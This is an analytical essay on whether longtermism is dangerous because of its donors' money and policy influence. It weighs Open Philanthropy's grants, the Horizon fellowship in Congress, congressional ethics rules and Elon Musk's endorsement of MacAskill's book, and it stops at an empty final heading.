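# Longtermism's funding and policy influence as a reason for calling it dangerous

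## The argument from money and influence

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Its best-known defenders are philosophers with ties to Oxford, among them Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* introduced the idea to general readers in 2022. They argue that if humanity survives for as long as it might, future people will vastly outnumber those alive today. If each of those lives matters as much as a present one, even a slight improvement in the odds of a good future can outweigh a great deal of good done now. Longtermists therefore concentrate on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and they usually rank advanced AI and engineered pathogens highest.

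Longtermism developed within effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reason to find how to do the most good. Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can in 2009, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity, and the movement's early causes were global poverty and factory farming. Many effective altruists are still not longtermists. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose ethics inspired the movement, doubts that humanity stands at a uniquely decisive moment and thinks that helping people out of poverty is as good a bet as almost anything else. Critics often name effective altruism when they mean longtermism, or the reverse.

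Some of those critics call longtermism dangerous, partly because very rich donors back it and people who hold the view have reached the offices where governments make policy.

### The funders

The largest funder of work on existential risk from AI is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Most of its money still comes from the couple. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Coefficient Giving's communications director wrote that for most of its history it had operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and attributed the name change to the growing number of other donors it now advises. The post also describes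 changes that affect how easily outsiders can follow the money. The old name referred partly to the organization's unusual openness, which included publishing notes from nearly every conversation with experts, but the staff found that this did not scale. Each fund now displays its own featured grants, replacing a single shared database.

Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put the organisation's giving to date at $7 billion and its expected giving for 2026 at $2 billion. Much of that money has nothing to do with the far future. When it announced its change of name from Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving (2025) listed malaria vaccine trials, housing reform and farm animal welfare among its achievements, along with the AI safety work it had funded since 2015. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations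 for 2027–2028*, announced funding that brought its commitments to GiveWell's global health recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years. But the AI grants do have a longtermist origin. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from about 2020, placed them in a "longtermism-motivated portfolio".

Other donors are smaller. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), which is based partly on best guesses, credits Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to major donors, with $60 million for AI safety in 2025 and an expected $350 million in 2026. It puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, at $35 million for 2025. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX was another big source of funding until it went bankrupt in November 2022.

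### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Donors and organisations aligned with longtermism have substantial influence on policy.
2. That influence is longtermist.
3. Either longtermism recommends harmful things, or the influence is improper in itself.

So longtermism is dangerous in practice, not merely mistaken.

Critics who call longtermism dangerous have to show that it is influential as well as mistaken, because plenty of mistaken moral theories are confined to journals and do no harm. They also have to show that the influence is longtermist, since a longtermist donor may also fund unrelated causes, and an official may worry about AI for reasons that have nothing to do with people a million years from now.

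The last premise combines two objections that need different evidence. The content objection is that longtermism recommends harmful things, so its influence spreads harm. The process objection is that the influence is wrong whatever it promotes, because it is hidden, self-interested or unaccountable, or because it crowds out others.

If a critic proves that longtermist money shaped an AI bill, that alone does not support the objection to longtermism's content. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone will count the same bill as a success, since influence only multiplies the good or harm in the advice. The critic has to show separately that the advice is bad, which means arguing with the philosophy.

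Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who had spent some months as a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, cited longtermism's funding and influence as a reason to call it dangerous in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). One target was a calculation by Greaves and MacAskill. Suppose 10¹⁴ people are yet to be born, and a project cuts the probability of near-term extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶ lives, so the project is worth as much as saving a million people. Torres finds it absurd to be indifferent between saving a million living people and shifting the odds so slightly. Greaves and MacAskill's influence is good if their reasoning is right, but if Torres is right, a government that took such calculations literally would abandon real people for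 almost nothing.

The strength of this argument depends on which version of longtermism is in question. The definition above makes the long-run future *a* key priority, and a government could accept that while spending most of its budget on people alive today. Most of the alarming trade-offs come from strong longtermism, which makes the long-run future *the* priority.

A critic who makes the process objection does not need to dispute the arithmetic. A donor who secretly paid the staff of a health ministry would do wrong even if every clinic the ministry opened were a good one. The critic does need a standard of proper influence and evidence that longtermists fall short of it. But if the fault lies in rich people steering public policy without answering to voters, then foundations with no interest in the far future share it, and longtermism does not explain it. To blame longtermism itself,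 the critic has to show that it makes improper methods more likely or worse. Torres suggests that people who believe the stakes are cosmic may feel entitled to use extraordinary means against anyone in their way. That is a psychological prediction, and it needs cases to support it. Torres's cases, of colleagues who dropped collaborations under pressure and critics who feared reprisals, concern conduct inside a research community, not in government.

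### Who has made the charge

In a 2021 essay, Torres objects mainly to the content of longtermism. The essay calls it "an immensely dangerous ideology" because, on Torres's reading, it gives people a moral excuse to ignore any catastrophe that leaves some of humanity alive, including climate change. Torres brings up money to explain why the idea is popular, arguing in Current Affairs that rich people like longtermism because it excuses them from worrying much about global poverty and lets them feel virtuous about it. The examples are Tallinn, who had said that climate change is not an existential risk unless there is runaway warming; Elon Musk, who gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015; and Peter Thiel, who gave the keynote at an effective altruism summit in 2013. This is evidence about what billionaires think and where they give, and only weak evidence about what governments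 do.

A year later, in *Selling “longtermism”*, Torres (2022) put more emphasis on how the movement had spread. In the first phase, Torres wrote, it spread by "infiltrating governments", urging people to take high-paying jobs so that they could donate, and "wooing billionaires like Elon Musk", who had just called MacAskill's book a close match for his own philosophy. The second phase was a publicity campaign for that book. Torres also wrote that effective altruism had $46.1 billion in committed funding, and quoted a report that longtermism was gaining ground around the United Nations.

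The most specific evidence of concealment in that article concerns how MacAskill defined "longtermism" in a 2019 forum post. He had more sympathy with a strong definition but chose a weak one, partly because policymakers and business leaders would find it attractive. Torres reads this as marketing, a way of getting a radical doctrine past people who would reject it if they saw all of it. But MacAskill explained his reasoning in public, which weakens the charge of concealment. He also thought that most of what longtermists want would follow if people accepted the weaker claim, and movements often campaign for a modest version of their beliefs. Still, it would be misleading to treat a minister's agreement that the future matters as consent to the strong view.

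Luke Kemp, a political scientist who studies catastrophic risk, made a related complaint. In 2021 he and Zoe Cremer, then a research scholar at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wrote *Democratising Risk*, a paper against what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which they found most clearly in Bostrom's work. They criticised how the field defines existential risk and how freely it assigns probabilities to it, and they wanted a wider public to have a say in judgements that affect everybody. Kemp takes extinction seriously as a subject but objects to the small circle that has dominated it.

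*The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023) is the fullest statement of both objections together. Crary, a philosopher, objects to longtermism's content because she thinks longtermists assess wellbeing from a detached, god's-eye standpoint, which hides injustices that people can see only if they know the history behind them. She concludes that longtermists do not challenge the economic arrangements that made their donors rich, and that this is why the donors like them. She applies the argument to both weak and strong longtermism.

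Crary's process objection is about philanthropy. Private foundations, she writes, shape civic life "without real public answerability", and because governments exempt them from tax, they spend money that voters could otherwise have directed. Longtermist organisations joined this system as they grew. Crary treats the suspicion of fraud around Bankman-Fried as secondary, because she thinks the corruption would remain even if everybody obeyed the law. This makes her position harder to refute with evidence of good conduct. It also means that her process objection applies, by her own account, to "other wealthy private foundations", and only the philosophical half of her article singles out longtermism as worse.

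In September 2026 the charge gained much more powerful supporters. After several AI industry leaders had called for slower development, the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations linked to effective altruism that were lobbying for tougher rules. Scribner (2026) collected these statements in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the military, as Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. The officials named effective altruism,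 and Scribner made the link to longtermism, explaining that concern with AI is strongest among the movement's longtermists.

The two groups of critics want nearly opposite things. Torres and Crary want attention and money for people who are suffering now from poverty, racism or a warming climate, and they distrust longtermism because it flatters the rich and leaves the economy as it is. The officials want AI companies to build faster and argue that the safety agenda would let China take the lead. Nolan and Forlini read the officials' campaign as an attempt to discredit public worry about AI before it leads to legislation. Crary thinks longtermists are too comfortable with Silicon Valley, while Sacks sees them as a threat to it. Both groups believe that longtermists or their allies have real influence. Their agreement is weaker evidence of that influence than it might be, because officials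 who oppose regulation have a strong incentive to present its supporters as a small, well-funded sect.

### Is it a lot of money?

An early reply to Torres was that the evidence of longtermism's influence was weak. In another 2021 essay, Torres had cited a $1.5 million gift from Musk that reached the Future of Humanity Institute, and Thiel's donations to an AI research institute, which totaled a little over $1 million by 2013. These sums are small for such rich men and modest for research funding generally. Essay prizes, scholarships and plans to place longtermists in policy jobs show that people hoped for influence, not that they had it. Longtermism's effect had been tiny compared with that of feminism or environmentalism, both of which have changed laws and daily life.

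The $46.1 billion figure does not refute this reply, because it estimates pledges to effective altruism as a whole, including global health. MacAskill's estimate in May 2022, before FTX collapsed, was $30 billion. Crary estimated that EA-affiliated groups were actually directing a little over $400 million a year, about 1% of the pledges.

The reply that this funding is a few million dollars from a couple of billionaires is out of date about the amounts, though. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. The organisation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025. Biosecurity grants rose from $30 million to $65 million and then to more than $150 million.

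It is less clear that the money buys influence on policy. The largest grants in the 2026 post go to research, and better methods for testing models, for example, do not by themselves change votes in Congress. Those grants are $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation working on AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), more than $70 million over two years for the laboratory Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of the technology. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that funding for technical safety research alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

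Field-building is a more plausible route to influence because it trains experts whom companies and governments can hire. According to the letter, the MATS training programme had five fellows in its first cohort and now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each, and its alumni make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some large companies and government institutes. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, said in the interview with Smith that philanthropy can build expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that its experts are "the kinds of people who could then get hired by the regulators". This influence is slow and indirect, and whether one calls it a public service or a way to place allies inside the regulator depends on the process objection.

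The argument depends on how much money goes to policy work, but there is little evidence of the amount. Coefficient Giving's 2026 post does not give a separate figure, and a search found none elsewhere. The organisation has, however, just hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. *Request for Proposals* lists a call for AI governance projects, due in January 2026, with typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. Coefficient Giving excluded proposals without likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy listed 37 grants between 2015 and 2020 that had AI governance as at least part of their purpose, but gave no total. It estimated that 22 of them went almost entirely to AI governance. Recipients of the 37 grants included established Washington think tanks such as the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

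Campaign spending is easier to count but harder to link to longtermism. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that political committees favouring AI safety or hostile to the AI industry spent $44.4 million on the 2026 midterm elections, against $27.9 million from committees backed by the industry's investors and executives. The $44.4 million came from a network financed largely by the AI company Anthropic and from populist groups that drew on money from teachers' unions and Democratic donors. None of it appears among Coefficient Giving's grants, and little of the populist money has any evident connection with longtermism.

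A total for policy grants would in any case settle less than either side might hope, because influence may depend little on the amount spent. Open Philanthropy began its account of AI governance with a story from 1991, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the nuclear weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union. The task force presented its report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting that Carnegie's president had arranged. Within weeks the senators had built a consensus, and the resulting law put hundreds of millions of dollars into securing and dismantling those weapons. Open Philanthropy told the story as an inspiration for its own grants, so it was open about wanting that kind of effect. If one report and one meeting can do so much, paying a few well-placed policy staff may affect policy more than giving a billion dollars to laboratories.

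## What Politico reported about fellows and think tanks in Washington

The best-documented evidence for the argument's first premise, about influence on policy, is Brendan Bordelon's article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in Politico on 13 October 2023. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Congress was then working out how to regulate AI, and very few of its staff understood the technology.

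### How the fellowship worked

In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first cohort of fellows. The founders of the Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy, then set up Horizon as a separate nonprofit that could pay the fellows itself. Horizon chose and trained specialists in AI and biotechnology and paid their salaries while they worked in a government office or think tank.

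By October 2023, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's main lieutenants on AI legislation, had Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had just proposed requiring companies to get a government license to develop advanced AI. Current and former fellows also worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

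Politico cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets nonprofits pay such people, both in agencies and on Capitol Hill. This is easier to confirm for agencies than for Capitol Hill. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guide from the federal personnel office, describes temporary assignments between the federal government and universities, state governments and "other eligible organizations", which could cover a fellow at the Department of Defense. But the definition of a federal agency in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, names executive agencies and bodies such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. It lets the personnel office add similar agencies but does not mention senators' offices. Congress's ethics rules allow fellows paid by outside organizations but restrict what they may work on.

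### The think-tank grants

Open Philanthropy spent far more on think tanks than on the first fellows. In April 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI, and in May another $10 million for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had discretion over how to spend both grants. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny had run before joining the Biden White House, received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. Those four grants total $112.5 million, more than 37 times the sum set aside for the fellowship. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) also received several grants, including one in 2020 for Paul Scharre's work. Scharre later argued for licensing advanced AI.

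All three think tanks defended their independence. RAND's spokesperson said strict guidelines stop any funder from influencing its conclusions. CSET's spokesperson said the center had complete discretion over its research, and that some of its researchers concentrated on harms AI was already causing. CNAS said it takes no institutional positions on policy. These assurances are hard to check from outside, and they address only part of the worry. A funder can shape a debate without dictating conclusions, by choosing researchers whose views it already likes or by paying for a lot more work on one subject.

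Some evidence suggests that Open Philanthropy did not make its early grants to secure a particular law. In about 2020, it wrote in an account of its AI governance grants that it did not know whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it, for example by favouring countries with lower safety standards. It had no concrete list of policies it wanted. It therefore probably did not fund CSET's launch with licensing in mind, although its views may have hardened by 2023.

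A week after Politico's article, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described more groups, most of them linked to effective altruism. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its funding from Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance. The Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy also funded, had just registered its first federal lobbyist. But the founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation said he was funding it himself, and the AI Policy Institute had started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. Counting every organisation that worried about AI catastrophe as part of Open Philanthropy's network would therefore exaggerate its size.

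### The objections and the replies

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft bills or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. Open Philanthropy's own website had listed "drafting legislation" among the things fellows would do. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, denied that the organisation, its funders or its grantees were after money. His denial addresses the charge of self-enrichment but not Stretton's point about policy interests, which Open Philanthropy plainly had. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, came closer to answering that point by saying that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals".

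David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to the use of an intermediary, which he thought suggested an attempt to hide the programme's ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a supposedly independent foundation. Levine replied that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were its consultants. Zwetsloot said that Horizon now operated independently and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from it. Disclosing those figures would have made their claims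 of independence more convincing.

In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, published in Fortune's newsletter, Lazzaro (2023) went further than Skaggs and wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. This overstates the secrecy. Although the money behind Horizon was harder to see, Bordelon found many of the placements on Horizon's public website, which also showed that Blumenthal's fellow had worked at OpenAI.

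The two organisations also said that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Politico found a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. The same document said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's later web page left out the passage about shared interests. The document does not prove that the denial was false, because a programme can welcome people who agree with its funder without requiring agreement. It makes it likely, however, that people already worried about catastrophe were more inclined to apply.

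Heinrich's spokesperson said the fellow always worked under senior aides and the senator decided policy. Young's spokesperson said his fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said its fellow, whom the committee had since hired, had worked mostly on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, which included several provisions on AI research. Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator made his own decisions but would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Rounds's office did not reply.

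### What the ethics rules say

Both chambers of Congress generally ban private support for official work. In 1977 a House commission asked whether a corporation, a businessman "or anyone else" should pay for the House's business, and concluded that nobody should, according to a letter in the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022). Fellowships are an exception if they mainly benefit the fellow's education and give no undue advantage to special interests. House offices should not give fellows duties that benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, except through what the fellow learns. A scientist on a drug company's payroll may join the Science Committee as a fellow, but may not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. The House Ethics Committee concedes that it technically cannot enforce its rules against people who are not House employees.

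The Senate has a similar restriction. The Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars a fellow funded mainly by a single company, individual or industry from working on issues related to that funder's interest. Elsewhere in the guidance, the committee applies the restriction to any outside entity that funds a fellowship.

Whether a Horizon fellow in the Senate could properly work on AI depends on what counts as an interest. If only financial interests count, the fellow would break the rule only when the funder stood to make money. If policy interests also count, as Stretton believed, a fellow paid with Open Philanthropy money would be barred from almost any work on AI legislation. Much of what other fellows do would also be barred, since professional societies often sponsor fellows in the fields where they want better policy. Bordelon reported no ruling by either ethics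 committee that a Horizon fellow had broken the rules.

POGO applied its strict reading to other industries long before turning to AI. Its *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* describes Peter Winokur, who joined Senator Harry Reid's office in 2001 and wrote energy legislation there for almost four years. An engineers' association that published its own energy proposals paid his $120,000 salary. POGO also places fellows in Congress, so it does not object to the practice itself, but it makes them agree not to work on anything that would benefit POGO.

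Senate supervisors must publicly report a fellow's pay and its source when the fellow arrives, every quarter, and when the fellowship ends. The House had no such requirement when POGO examined the system. Even in the Senate, fellowship programmes did not have to reveal where their own money came from. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* gives the example of an Asian Pacific American institute whose fellows correctly reported that it paid them, although the programme's sponsors included Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute. A form that named Horizon and left out Open Philanthropy would have been just as correct. Skaggs was complaining about a real gap, but Congress had left it open to every sponsor, and many offices ignored the existing rules. Of 230 Senate fellows listed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS)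 between 2008 and 2018, only 30% had filed both required forms.

### Other people's fellows

Levine and Zwetsloot both pointed out that other groups pay for technology fellows in Congress, and named AAAS and TechCongress. Seven weeks after the first article, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) examined these groups. AAAS has sent scientists to Congress for 50 years, mostly with money from government, foundations and nonprofits. In 2023 it added six AI fellows at the suggestion of Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the funding. Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, each took one of the six.

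AAAS said that the companies had no say in who was selected or where they went, much the same defence as Open Philanthropy's. Stretton was unconvinced by this one too, and said most people would worry if big banks paid staff who worked on the Banking Committee. The financial conflict is more obvious here than in Horizon's case, because these companies were paying for advisers to the legislature that might regulate them.

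But the comparison helps Horizon less than it might, because the programmes are not fully separate. Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 towards the AI fellows, and Impala's profile of Horizon's grantmaking, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, lists TechCongress as a recent grantee.

TechCongress is also more cautious. Its founder, Travis Moore, was a congressional aide who once understood a cybersecurity bill so poorly that he asked a big technology company for help, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". The programme started with money from LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, but by 2023 it refused corporate donations and was wary of applicants who wanted to work only on AI. Horizon, by contrast, recruits people for their expertise in AI and other emerging technologies. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the programme had placed 130 fellows, 35 of whom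 had become permanent congressional staff. If fellows from other programmes join the permanent staff at a similar rate, those programmes will still have influence after the fellowships end.

Congress depends on all these programmes partly because it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and has not paid for enough experts since. Zwetsloot said that permanent staff would be better and that he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. Congress still lacks the office, and *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reported another bill to bring it back.

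### Horizon since 2023

Horizon has grown. By the summer of 2025 it said it had more than 85 fellows and alumni, and in 2026 it recruited another cohort to start in 2027. According to a job notice at Rutgers, the new fellows will receive funding for one to two years of full-time work in executive offices, Congress or think tanks.

Tax filings now partly answer the question that Zwetsloot left open. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles them, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million of this, or 39%. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage many donor-advised funds, whose donors can recommend grants without being named in public filings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the couple's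 real share is well above 39%.

The Senate Ethics Committee's *Code of Official Conduct Training* (2026) requires personal financial disclosure from fellows paid $151,661 or more. Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship* puts Horizon fellows' pay at $113,000, which is below that threshold, so the public record contains little about individual fellows' finances.

### Did any of it change policy?

Politico established that Open Philanthropy's money had put people in important offices, but not that those people had changed a law or a senator's mind. Photographs showed two Horizon fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023, but attending meetings is a normal part of a staffer's job. Many other people were trying to influence the same senators, and Lazzaro noted that five big technology companies had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

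The licensing proposal is the obvious place to look for an effect on policy. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist and well-known effective altruist, emailed a detailed licensing plan to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already seen it, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said this was because the plan was not yet final. Matheny later recommended licensing to the House Science Committee, and by September Blumenthal and Hawley had included licensing in their framework.

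RAND's researchers may have influenced the senators, but the order of events also fits other explanations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also urged Congress to license advanced AI, and Blumenthal may have found him more persuasive than a think tank's draft or a fellow's advice. Bordelon did not report whether Blumenthal's office had received Alstott's plan. The clearest sign of persuasion in the article is Senator Mitt Romney's remark that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", though his wording suggests he was already frightened.

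The framework did not become law either. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of House members was still asking House leaders to advance AI guardrails, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that two months later a technology industry coalition wanted the next Congress to set safety standards. If the fellows and grants were meant to get a licensing regime through Congress, they had failed after three years.

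There is stronger evidence that RAND influenced the executive branch. Politico later reported that RAND helped draft President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Helping to write an order is a much more direct way to change policy than having a fellow in a senator's office, though it doesn't show which provisions the White House would have included anyway. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so any effect RAND had through it was short-lived.

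To show that a fellow changed a policy, a critic would need something like a dated memo or draft whose language the office then adopted, or a senator who changed position after the fellow arrived and credited the fellow's advice. It would also help to compare offices that hosted fellows with similar offices that wanted one but did not get one. Such evidence is rare even in stronger cases. Senator Lisa Murkowski publicly thanked Benjamin Reinke, a fellow on a $60,000 stipend from the American Nuclear Society, for months of work on an energy bill that the society endorsed, but POGO could not find out which sections he had worked on.

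To show that a grant changed policy, the critic would have to trace an idea from the funded research into the law and then show that the law would have been different without it. The 1991 law on Soviet nuclear weapons comes closest to meeting this test, because Ash Carter, who co-wrote the foundation-funded report, presented it and then stayed to draft the bill with aides to Senators Nunn and Lugar. But Carter and William Perry later recalled that the senators and their staff had already been working on a similar plan, so the foundations may have improved the law or sped it up without being the reason it exists.

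## Whether the influence is longtermist: Musk's endorsement and other evidence

Even if donors with longtermist ties have influence in Washington, they may not be spreading longtermism. Critics who think they are spreading it often cite Elon Musk. On 2 August 2022, Musk shared MacAskill's announcement of *What We Owe the Future* on Twitter, called the book "worth reading" and added, "This is a close match for my philosophy." Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says This Upcoming Book Is 'Close Match' For His Philosophy* noted at the time that the book was not yet out.

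### What critics inferred

Torres had called Musk a longtermist two weeks before the post, in Salon's *How Elon Musk sees the future* (2022). The main evidence was that in May 2022 Musk had retweeted a description of Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" as probably the most important paper ever written. Torres admitted that people sometimes retweet things they don't endorse, but argued that Musk's rockets, brain implants, worries about falling birth rates and fear of superintelligent machines make most sense if he follows Bostrom.

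After the endorsement, Marx (2022), in *Elon Musk's useful philosopher*, wrote that billionaires were adopting longtermism and investing billions to spread it among people with corporate and political power. He added that it gave their existing plans "a seemingly moral (and scholarly) makeover". In an interview with Midlane (2025), in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, Torres cited Musk's time running DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, as proof that the ideology was powerful. By then Torres was attacking a family of ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, under the name TESCREAL.

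These writers move between three claims: that Musk agrees with MacAskill's book, that longtermism guides what Musk does, and that Musk's power is therefore longtermism's power. Musk's post is direct evidence only for the first, and weak evidence even for that. Andrew Yang and Matt Yglesias also tweeted about the book, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, but nobody treats their careers as longtermist projects.

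Still, Musk probably does share some of MacAskill's outlook. In a 2022 TED interview he described his driving philosophy as "to expand the scope and scale of consciousness", biological and digital, which is close to what many longtermists hope for. But other labels fit him too. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk sees humanity's purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (2025) compared his ideas with those of Nick Land, a philosopher associated with accelerationism, the view that technology should drive capitalism to grow as fast as possible. According to the commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Musk no longer seems very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as conscious and intelligent AIs do. A few longtermists might accept that outcome, but most longtermist work on AI aims to prevent it.

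### Musk's record

Marx's remark about a makeover suggests that Musk's plans came before longtermism, and the dates support this. Musk founded SpaceX in 2002, a year before Bostrom published "Astronomical Waste" and about 15 years before anyone used the word "longtermism". Musk did not get the idea of going to Mars from longtermism, though he may have found better arguments for it there.

Bostrom's paper also offers a way to test whether its reasoning guides Musk. Bostrom estimated that computers built across our local supercluster of galaxies could run at least 10³⁸ simulated human lives per century, so every second of delay in settling space loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose only 1% of that time, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage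 point would be worth roughly as much as avoiding the whole delay. If Musk took this reasoning literally, he would be willing to wait a very long time for safer AI.

Musk has sometimes acted in ways consistent with longtermist concern about AI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, though he also founded the AI company xAI that same month and has raced to catch up with its rivals. In 2024 he supported a California bill on AI safety. By early 2026 the people who had formed xAI's safety team had left. According to the commentary on his interview with Patel, Musk responded that safety teams have no power and exist to reassure outsiders.

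Some of Musk's explanations do sound longtermist. In an email that surfaced during the lawsuit over his Tesla pay, he justified his compensation package partly by the need to reduce existential risk by settling Mars. *Musk's questionable existential risk rhetoric amidst legal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called this jarring. People on the forum also discussed, in *Musk says destroying Twitter was necessary to preserve*, reports that he had linked his takeover of Twitter to humanity's future and Mars. The New Statesman (2026) gave a different motive, a desire to fight "wokeness" and restore the power of bosses. An argument that can justify both a pay package and the purchase of a social network can justify almost anything that makes Musk richer, so his use of it is weak evidence of what motivates him. *Dark Shadows under the Ivory Tower* (Cuenca and Caro, 2024) likewise found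 that the logic of his ideology fits his commercial interests.

His giving is easier to measure. The $10 million he gave the Future of Life Institute in 2015 mattered a great deal to a tiny field, but it is less than a tenth of 1% of the $14.7 billion the Musk Foundation now holds. Internazionale's *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026), translated from The Economist, reported that the foundation's website has just 33 words, which list AI safety and space exploration among its causes, and that Musk regards his for-profit companies as his great contribution to humanity. According to Novak's *How Much Charity Would It Take for People to Like Elon Musk?* (2026), he suggested in July 2026 that he would give away a lot of money before it became worthless. If he does, where the money goes will be better evidence than the 2022 post.

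The Conversation called Musk's record "choppy" when compared with the ideals of effective altruism. In 2021 he offered to give $6 billion to the UN's World Food Programme if it could prove that the sum would end world hunger. The agency replied with a plan to save 42 million people from starvation. There is no public sign that he paid, though he soon gave a similar amount to his own foundation. This is evidence against calling him an effective altruist, but it is hardly evidence about whether he is a longtermist, since a strict longtermist might also have kept the money for something else.

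### Whose power is it?

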